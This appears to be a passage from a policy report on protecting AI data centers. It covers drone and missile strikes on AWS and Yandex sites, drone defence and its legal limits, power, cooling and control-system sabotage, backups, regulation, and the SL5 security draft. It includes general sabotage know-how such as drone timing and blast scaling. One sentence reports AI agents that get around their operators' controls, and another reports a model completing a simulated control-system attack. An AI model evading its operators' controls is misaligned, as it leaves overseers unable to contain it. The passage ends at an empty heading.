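Press accounts differ on some details. 404 Media attributes the fires to missiles in its headline, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports only one damaged site in the UAE. AWS's notice is the better source on both points. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also reports a later cruise missile strike in Bahrain. AWS has confirmed only that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April and has not given a cause.

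That second loss took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved to other regions.

Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and exceeded what AWS had built its services to survive. Separate zones protect very well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two in the same month would be about 0.03 per cent. But failures aren't independent when an enemy chooses the targets, and Iran disabled two of the three UAE zones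 within days.

### Data centers in Ukraine and Russia

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers and phone networks in September 2026. It had hit at least six data centers by mid-October, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), and an attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line service to about 100,000 homes in the Kyiv region. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called his country's strikes on the internet company Yandex a response in kind.

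| Date | Yandex site | AI supercomputers there | Effect on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire, complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | None | Several modules disabled, partial shutdown |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Galushkin | Damaged infrastructure, complete shutdown |

TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) places the supercomputers that Yandex used to develop its AI models at two sites, and drones stopped both from operating. It is less certain whether the drones damaged the machines themselves. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) said this was unclear for the two supercomputers at Sasovo.

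The attacks continued on 14 October, when drones hit what KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls Russia's biggest data center. It appears to be an unfinished site that the Council on Foreign Relations says belongs to the bank Sberbank. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls Yandex's 63-megawatt Kaluga site the largest, so the ranking may depend on whether unfinished buildings count.

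The Russian technology site CNews reports a strike on a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 2 December. The extent of the damage was unknown. Russia's defence ministry claimed that Ukraine's army used the data center to process satellite images.

### Detecting and intercepting drones

As Chan points out, the guards, fences and cameras at AWS's sites are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a drone. An owner can add radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker describes these systems in a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine (2026) published in translation, and notes that radio sensors cannot detect some newer drones, which send no control signals. Cameras are less useful in fog, and buildings and hills can hide a low-flying drone from radar.

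Defenders also have very little time to respond. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second, so if radar detects it 5 kilometres away, they have 100 seconds. The SL5 draft gives guards five minutes to reach an open-storage room; that much warning of a drone would require detecting it 15 kilometres away. Few companies can put sensors that far out, so most would depend on a national warning network.

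Most drones near a site will be harmless. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* reports more than 13,000 unauthorized drone flights at power generation facilities in 2024, a year with no known campaign of drone attacks on American power plants. If a site shut down its computers at every sighting, the shutdowns would cause much of the disruption a saboteur wants.

Once the defenders have identified an attack, they can jam the drone or shoot it down. Jamming interferes with the drone's control link or satellite navigation, but doesn't stop one that can find its way without either. Interceptors work against more types of drone, but a large enough attack can still get through. If the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each drone, then:

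P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (chance of stopping each drone)^(number of drones)

| Chance of stopping each drone | 1 drone | 5 drones | 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The table makes the defence look better than it is, because drones that arrive together may outnumber the interceptors ready to fire. Russia claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Even if that is true, enough got through to shut down the data center. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, according to Hindustan Times. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of them would still have let more than 140 through.

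Attackers can also afford many attempts. The Ukrainian company Firepoint said its FP-1 drones carried out the Kaluga strike. An FP-1 cost about $55,000 according to press reports in 2025, so twenty would cost $1.1 million, roughly a crime syndicate's budget on RAND's scale. A state could easily afford that, though a syndicate would struggle to launch the drones unnoticed.

### Who may shoot down a drone?

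An American company that detects a drone attack has few legal ways to stop it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Communications Act forbids private use of jammers. Four federal agencies warned in 2020 that even detecting a drone may break wiretapping laws if the sensor reads messages between the drone and its operator. They saw fewer legal problems with radar and cameras.

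Congress has exempted the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security from some of these laws so that they can protect certain sites. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, extended powers against drones to state and local police who have completed federal training, but not to private companies. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) reported in August that aviation law still severely limited what operators could do.

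The change gives many data centers a responder with legal powers in their own county. But officers with only 100 seconds' warning would already need to be at the site with the right equipment.

Private companies in Britain may not use jammers either. In October 2025 the government announced plans to give soldiers new powers to shoot down drones threatening military bases, but these did not cover private data centers. Ukraine's government went further in November 2025, when it began a trial that allows companies running critical infrastructure to form air defense groups under military command.

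Keeping these weapons out of private hands makes sense in peacetime, because an interceptor that misses comes down somewhere else, a jammer can disrupt aircraft and phones, and a guard may mistake a hobbyist's drone for an attack. These risks are easier to accept in a country under nightly attack. An owner in a peaceful country might do better to ask the government for a defense plan than for weapons. In an article reposted on longform.social, security consultant John Bekisz considers car bombs and smuggled explosives a more realistic threat to American data centers than air attack.

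### Walls, burial and distance

Owners can legally strengthen their buildings. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggested screens around generators and ventilation units, and overhead nets that make a site harder to observe from the air. Nets and screens may also set off a small warhead before it reaches the equipment. Thick concrete can withstand a larger warhead, and burying the server hall can protect it even better.

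Burying the data hall leaves some essential equipment exposed. Cooling towers or fans normally stay on the surface, along with the generators' air intakes and the connection to the grid. An attacker who can't destroy the chips can still shut them down by hitting the surface equipment. Burial would be most useful to an owner who could replace that equipment quickly but not the chips.

Spacing limits how much one hit can destroy. Engineers use a simple rule to compare explosions of different sizes:

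Distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure ∝ (mass of explosive)^(1/3)

If a wall could withstand 50 kilograms of explosive at 30 metres (an invented figure), it could withstand 400 kilograms at 60 metres, because eight times the explosive only doubles the distance the wall needs. A modest gap between halls therefore gives useful protection against near misses. It also helps keep fire from spreading, but it doesn't help against an attacker who sends a second drone to the second hall.

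A 60-metre gap between halls hardly slows the computers, because a signal crosses that distance in optical fibre in about 0.3 microseconds. Crossing 100 kilometres takes 500 microseconds. Ordinary training methods can therefore work across halls spread over a campus, but halls spread across a country may require the less tightly connected methods described earlier.

### Power, cooling and cables

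The regional governor said the strikes at Vladimir also damaged electrical substations and cut power in parts of the city. By Sunday morning, crews had restored about 80 per cent of the electricity in the affected areas. A data center that loses grid power normally runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start.

At a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour, generators powering a 100-megawatt site burn 25,000 litres an hour, or 1.2 million litres (about 40 tanker loads) in two days. If the roads are closed or the supplier is handling other emergencies, the generators can run only as long as the fuel in the site's tanks lasts.

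Several power lines are little help if they all pass through one substation. DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* describes an accident in which a substation fault left a site on diesel generators for about three hours, even though the site could run normally on any one of its lines. The generators supported the network control centers and other critical systems, but Yandex Cloud customers who used only the site's zone lost their service. An owner can reduce this risk by connecting to two substations that are far apart.

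A destroyed transformer can take far longer to replace than a damaged power line. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. An owner can store a spare in a separate, protected place, at a price that is small compared with the cost of idle chips. Hindustan Times reports that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average of $11.7 million per megawatt for developing the data center itself, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt. That leaves about $38 billion for computers. If they have a useful life of five years, each idle day wastes about $21 million.

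A loss of cooling leaves even less time to respond than a loss of power. If cooling stopped in a 10,000-cubic-metre hall where equipment gives off 10 megawatts of heat, the air alone would warm by 20 degrees in about 24 seconds. Walls and machinery absorb some of the heat, but the computers must still shut down quickly. About 210 cubic metres of chilled water, warming by 10 degrees, could absorb the heat for 15 minutes. That is enough time to start backup pumps or save a checkpoint, but not to repair a cooling tower.

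The network needs separate routes too. Two fibre cables in the same trench can fail together, so careful owners bring them into the building from opposite sides. In September 2025, damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed some Microsoft cloud traffic, but the company could reroute it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Iran's security chief threatened both data centers and subsea cables in October 2026. A training site that loses its cables can continue a run if all its data and chips are on site, but an inference site has to stop serving outside users.

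Even a brief loss of power or cooling can disrupt a data center long after both are restored. In August 2026 a storm cut the power and cooling to an American data center run by the AI cloud company Nebius. Engineers restored the cooling and stabilized the temperature in about six hours. According to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis us-central1 service disruption on August 19*, restarting the platform took much longer, and several steps required manual work. Owners therefore need to rehearse restarting an entire site, because restarting one server at a time would not reveal these problems.

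### Stopping a site through its control systems

A saboteur may be able to stop a data center's power or cooling without a drone. Operational technology controls the pumps, fans, generators and circuit breakers, and anyone who controls it remotely can stop a site without access to the servers. The SL5 draft's air gap protects the network that holds the weights, but the building's control system may have a separate connection so that a supplier can maintain the equipment.

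In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A data center can restore power the same way if it keeps manual controls and enough people who can use them.

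Equipment can keep running after its operators lose control of it. In December 2025 attackers sabotaged the control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The operators lost their remote connections, but the farms kept producing electricity. A data center would have similar protection if its cooling system continued at its last safe setting when it lost contact with the control room.

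Attackers have also found ways in through backup equipment. In 2022 the security company Armis disclosed serious flaws in widely used APC backup power units. Some of these flaws let an attacker take control of a unit through the internet. APC issued updates, but owners won't think to update a unit they don't know is online.

Good defences include a separate control network, no permanent remote access for suppliers, and temperature sensors that don't rely on the main system. The independent sensors matter because an attacker could show operators false readings, as Stuxnet did. Engineers can also install physical limits that no remote command can override. Such a limit might shut down a chip before it overheats. This would save the chip but still interrupt training, which may be a saboteur's only goal.

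Skilled attackers may become more common, since an AI model has already completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on a control system. Unlike a drone strike, a remote attack can also leave the owner unsure who carried it out, or whether there was an attack at all.

### Copies save the service, but not the chips

The best-protected service in these attacks had reserve computers in other countries. The Russian strike of 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

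In November, Yandex said it could not restore 2.84 per cent of its cloud customers' data, while those who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines. But a backup must also be reachable during the emergency. A Reuters report, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), quotes the owner of a dating app who couldn't get to his backup database because it too was in Yandex Cloud.

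A backup in another country is safer from the same attacker, but the law may forbid it. Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law makes it harder for companies such as Yandex to build backups abroad, according to military bloggers cited by Infobae. The UAE normally places strict limits on where domestic companies keep data, but it let some move data abroad after the Iranian strikes. An Oracle executive says customers now ask about a "digital embassy", which would let them move a protected service to another country under their own rules (The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)).

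Copying a model is much easier than moving a data center. A 10-terabyte checkpoint takes about 2.2 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. If a developer sent one to another region every day, it would lose about half a day of training on average in a strike, plus any work done during the transfer.

But the developer can't continue without chips to run the checkpoint on. Suppose a strike destroys 100,000 accelerators when a training run has 60 days left. If the developer has 20,000 similar chips elsewhere and the work scales perfectly, the rest of the run will take 300 days. If the destroyed chips were used for inference instead, the remaining 20,000 could serve users immediately, but only a fifth as many at once.

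Spare capacity can run out after an attack, when operators most need it. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity after the October strikes, less than the Kaluga site alone. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government requests it. This could keep essential services running, but ordinary cloud servers are a poor substitute for AI accelerators.

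Replacing accelerators takes money and time, and sometimes requires permission. A source cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant said Yandex might need up to six months to replace its damaged equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Russia can easily replace the Nvidia A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers, because the United States restricts their sale.

Friendly countries can face a milder version of this problem. Under current rules, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without an export licence only until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If a strike destroyed their chips after that date, they might need American approval as well as insurance money to replace them.

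### The UAE redesigns its campus

The UAE is planning a 5-gigawatt AI project, one of the largest outside the United States. The original plan put it all on a single campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the country was quietly revising the plan, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of Reuters' six anonymous sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

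Officials were considering putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The state can provide weapons that a private company in most countries could not legally use.

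If the UAE replaced the campus with ten equal sites, an attack that destroyed one would remove 500 megawatts, a tenth of the total. But the UAE would have to defend all ten sites. Air defences able to engage 20 drones at once could engage only two at each site if commanders divided them equally, while the attacker could send all its drones to one. Dispersal would therefore make the whole project much harder for Iran to destroy, although any single site would be easier to destroy. Losing one site could still interrupt a training run that needed all 5 gigawatts.

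The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is less flexible because construction has already begun. Two sources expected it to continue at its current site with some added protection from air attack. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The base could make air defences easier to provide, but Iran attacked the base during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location.

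G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final design, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described the revision as unfinished. It also reported that major AI construction across the Gulf had generally continued, despite further fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs.

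## What protection do current rules require, and what is in place?

The United States, the European Union and Britain all have rules that affect the security of AI sites, but the binding ones rarely specify how strong an attacker a site must be able to stop. The SL5 draft does, but it is voluntary. Companies' own promises fall between voluntary and binding, since at least one law now requires developers to publish them and forbids misleading people about whether they are kept.

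### Binding duties in the United States

The federal law that deals most directly with tampering is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act. It became law on 18 December 2025 and requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover tampering, theft, insider threats, counterfeit parts and poisoned data. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers used in work such as intelligence and military command.

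This law requires nothing of contractors until the Pentagon turns the framework into procurement rules. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the rules would go into the Pentagon's contracting regulations and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for assessing defence contractors. Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a progress report in mid-June 2026. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of tighter security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

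The law covers systems that the Pentagon acquires, including their weights, code and training data. It may therefore not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research, although such models are the main focus of the SL5 draft.

A Senate bill would require some of the Pentagon's AI suppliers to report how they protect their systems, but the reporting rules would set no minimum level of protection. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the proposal, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights from theft and tampering,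 and recertify the report every 90 days. They would also have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any incident that posed an acute national security risk.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a developer with modest defences can comply by describing them honestly.

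Several other federal rules apply to data centers in general. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, lists government review of foreign investment and real estate, a Justice Department program on data security, and export controls. These mainly restrict who may invest in a site, obtain sensitive data or buy advanced chips, and deal less with whether the site could resist a break-in.

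### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the broadest security duty for AI developers. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

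The Act doesn't define "adequate", but its preamble gives examples such as securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets and controlling physical access. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which requires them to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This minimum is closer to SL3 than to SL5, though developers with more capable models are also supposed to consider other likely attackers.

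This law may also exempt models that their developers use only internally. The preamble says the duties shouldn't apply if the internal processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer would struggle to rely on this exemption if it sold a version of the same model, but a separate research model might qualify.

A second European law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, requires companies that provide data center or cloud services to manage risks to their computer systems and the systems' physical environment. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A regulation from 2024 adds detailed requirements on power and cooling supplies, the site perimeter and physical access. These requirements may matter more for an AI site than the AI Act, because they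 cover pumps and fences, which a saboteur could attack without reaching a model.

However, NIS2 doesn't count a company's in-house data center as a data center service. A landlord that rents a hall to a developer has these duties, but a developer that builds a hall only for its own use may not, unless it falls under NIS2 for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close that gap. The version introduced in November 2025 covers commercial data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity and in-house ones with at least 10 megawatts. Operators would have to manage risks and report serious incidents on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule, with fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover for the worst failures. Ministers decide when these duties begin. Britain has no equivalent of Article 55 for model developers.

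The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more official help in an emergency but doesn't by itself require them to do anything. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports on a similar US proposal, which would put the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a new AI sector and give the industry access to federal services and tools. If Britain is a guide, designation would help companies that want help but change little for the others.

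### NIST's unfinished standard

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, in a passage about sites for military and intelligence agencies. It also says private companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape", so it was unlikely to lead to a compulsory standard for everyone.

The first result was the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, which NIST published on 27 July 2026 and opened for comment until 25 September. It recommends that operators monitor the gateway closely, keep good logs, check every user and device continuously, and have a person approve a model before it goes into service. It also recommends designing training runs to survive faults. For example, if a machine fails partway through a training step, the others can recompute only the lost part instead of returning the run to a checkpoint. This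 would limit the damage from some kinds of sabotage as well as from accidents.

The draft analyses threats and offers basic recommendations, which private companies are free to ignore. It doesn't set requirements that an auditor could check a site against. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a companion effort, so it offers no guidance on screening technicians or protecting transformers. The omission of building controls could be a serious gap. WilmerHale notes that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw food away. The same kind of attack on a data center's cooling would shut down the computers.

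Voluntary NIST documents sometimes become compulsory. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which government contractors now have to implement. The firm expects the AI draft could enter contracts the same way once NIST finishes it. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but focuses mainly on data center operators and less on the companies that own the models.

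NIST does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop shows that more standards work is coming. Tomlinson spoke there about a framework for an AI data center security standard, separate from Guo's talk on the SP 800-239 analysis. A speaker from the University of Bristol described how a leading British AI supercomputer had adopted a general assessment framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which suggests that operators can make some progress with existing tools.

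American agencies have since put at least some effort into a different problem, AI agents that act without instructions and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such cases in October. An operator could also use some of these steps, such as confirming containment before restarting, after an outside attack.

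Much of the proposed legislation also addresses risks other than tampering. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November bill that would require the National Security Agency to examine powerful models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June made pre-release access voluntary and ruled out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. The bill's reviews would look for dangerous capabilities, so a model could pass even if it were kept in a poorly guarded building. Another bill, covered in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, asks NIST for voluntary standards against distillation, a form of theft in which outsiders copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in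 both parties for rules on leading models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

### The SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard

The SL5 draft is much more specific than NIST's, but it has no official status. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a researcher who goes by Guy published version 0.1 in March 2026. They lead the SL5 Task Force, which began a year earlier and has about 100 people in its technical group. The task force is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology.

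Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only what an organization must add or change, so a company that already follows the catalogue can easily see the extra work. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. A company that met all its requirements would still not reach SL5, because the draft leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. Those versions will also show how SL5 relates to the Pentagon's rules for secret data in the cloud.

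The goal is for leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft doesn't call for anyone to operate at that level now. Its acknowledgments include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, but note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement shows that the companies take the question seriously, but not that they have agreed to build anything.

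Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for a lower level, the "SL3 Standard", at NIST's July workshop, though RAND does not seem to have published the text. Many more sites could realistically meet SL3 than SL5. At the same workshop, Cosio presented AI705, which adapts the government's rules for classified facilities to AI data centers.

### What two gap analyses found

Before these drafts appeared, two think tanks had examined whether existing standards were good enough for AI. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 (an international standard) and SOC 2 (a common form of audit for technology companies). It looked for assumptions in these standards that don't hold for a data center that trains leading models and has a single owner and a single user.

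Existing standards are based partly on the assumption that dangerous traffic crosses the edge of the network, where a device can inspect it. But at a training site, most traffic runs between accelerators, on links that have no inspection point and carry too much data for ordinary monitoring tools. The standards also give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. They lack shared terms for incidents such as checkpoint manipulation or the sabotage of a training run, so two companies that suffered the same attack might report it quite differently.

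The Foundation concluded that nobody had designed the standards for AI training, not that the standards were bad. Developers must either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or invent their own rules. The Foundation recommends starting from the strictest version of SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, as the SL5 draft does. Its analysis covers in less detail sites that serve many customers, where different companies own the building, the chips and the model.

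The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, based *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* on interviews and other input from 21 experts in computer and hardware security. The paper, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, concludes that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. It describes attacks through stray signals, tampering with hardware before delivery, and theft of model weights as especially neglected. The experts' opinions can identify weaknesses but can't show how common they are. Chip makers also keep many designs secret, which makes independent research difficult.

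IAPS wants a new security standard introduced in phases, starting with today's best practices and later reaching the level needed to defend against states. It also recommends public research funding, sharing information about incidents, and relying less on Chinese components. A standard would also let developers show insurers, investors and customers how secure their sites are, which even companies that spend heavily on security currently have no simple way to do.

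### What the laboratories say they have reached

Companies usually publish what they intend to protect against, which doesn't show that they can. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, but not the most sophisticated state programs or insiders. Anthropic listed more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data. Its explanation was mostly about theft rather than sabotage.

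In 2025, Nevo criticized the other leading companies' security commitments. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He pointed out that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders, though DeepMind's framework did recommend SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Nevo also complained that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI's framework listed the kinds of controls it would use and committed the company to regular outside audits, but it didn't specify which attackers those controls had to stop.

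These plans date from 2025, and companies often revise such documents. The available hardware sets a firmer limit on how much protection a company could have. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that the accelerators on sale still lacked features that SL5 would require. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the processor next to the accelerator. A company that relied on those chips couldn't have met the draft in full, regardless of its guards and networks.

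Outside auditors have checked part of what the companies say. Many technology companies, including leading AI developers, hold SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates, for which an auditor confirms that the company has suitable controls and follows them. However, the Foundation for American Innovation found that these, among other standards, were not designed for AI training, and passing such an audit doesn't show that a site would stop a foreign intelligence service. No leading developer appears to have published an independent test of its security against RAND's scale. Such a test would be hard to publish in full because the details would help attackers find weaknesses, but an auditor could release only the level reached.

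Governments may not know much more than the public. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. A company can't easily be sure of that. Senator Banks says his bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs" to stop insider threats, which suggests the Pentagon lacks that visibility now.

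### How far to go, and how soon

Thiergart and colleagues argue for an early start because some measures can't be added quickly. New security features in a chip take years to develop, and a customer who asks for them after the design is finished has to wait for the next generation. Buildings also take a long time. At the average wait of 128 weeks reported for 2025, a power transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in May 2029, near the end of the period the task force is aiming for. IAPS adds that building protection in is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it.

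Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary gigawatt site costs about $38 billion according to Epoch AI's cost model, so that is comparable to the price of one or a few large sites without special security. He proposes starting with small pilot centers for inference and building the large ones only after the pilots have worked. He argues that developing the security tools doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the danger justifies it.

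One argument for doing less is that isolation slows everyday work. Researchers on a closed network wait longer for software, data and permission. If that slowed them by 10 per cent (an invented figure), a year's work would take 13.3 months. If isolation also wasted 5 per cent of the computing time on a gigawatt of computers, that would cost about $380 million a year at the earlier estimate of $21 million a day. A saboteur who could stop all work for six months would have to succeed about once every four and a half years to cause as much delay as the 10 per cent slowdown. A developer who thinks sabotage is less likely than that would expect to lose more time to the slowdown than to sabotage, but might still accept it to prevent theft or a hidden change to the model.

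Cheaper measures can stop many attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network, restricting access to checkpoints and preparing a response plan for AI incidents, none of which requires a new building. These steps are worth taking whatever happens with SL5, but Comer and Young found that they offer only limited protection. RAND says builders could start on a sealed inference center today, but it would suit only a few users.

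Much of the disagreement depends on how long a late start would cost. Suppose preparing a $38 billion site for SL5 during construction adds 5 per cent, or $1.9 billion, and the owner of an unprepared site would later have to shut it down for a retrofit. Early preparation pays for itself if the chance of needing SL5 is higher than this:

Break-even chance = cost of preparing early ÷ cost of the later shutdown

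| Length of the shutdown | Cost of idle computers | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.9 billion | 100% |
| 1 year | $7.6 billion | 25% |
| 2 years | $15.2 billion | 12.5% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real builders might pay far more. The table also leaves out the cost of the retrofit and the harm to everyone else if an attacker succeeded before it was finished, both of which would lower the break-even chance. If a retrofit took only three months, waiting would look sensible on these numbers. The case for starting now is much stronger for chips and buildings, where the delay is likely to be years. Air-gapping the network could wait, because its main drawback is the disruption to daily work, which lasts only while the gap is in place.

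Building early to this standard is risky because it is still at version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to change it substantially. A developer that built several distant halls to train one model across them might find that the final standard forbids such training. Nobody has demonstrated the six-month switch to SL5, which is another risk. An owner can reduce these risks by starting with features that would be useful under almost any standard, such as separate cables for the management network or space for better walls.

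Even a company that agrees these protections are needed may not want to pay for them. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor to use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, while a rival that spends nothing on security can move faster. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) calls relying on companies to defend themselves against a determined state "a recipe for failure" and compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national responsibility.

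Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure sites and have contractors run them, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. This would settle who pays and bring in intelligence agencies and armed protection that companies can't provide. It wouldn't guarantee security, since foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, according to IAPS. A developer would also have to move its most valuable work into a building that someone else controls.

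## Does strong defence calm rival states or provoke them?

Strong government-funded defences also change how other governments see a data centre. If a site is almost unbreakable, a rival can't easily tell whether its owner wants to protect a business or build something that nobody else could stop. Strategists disagree about whether leaving sites open to attack keeps the peace or invites an attack.

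### The case for leaving sites open to attack

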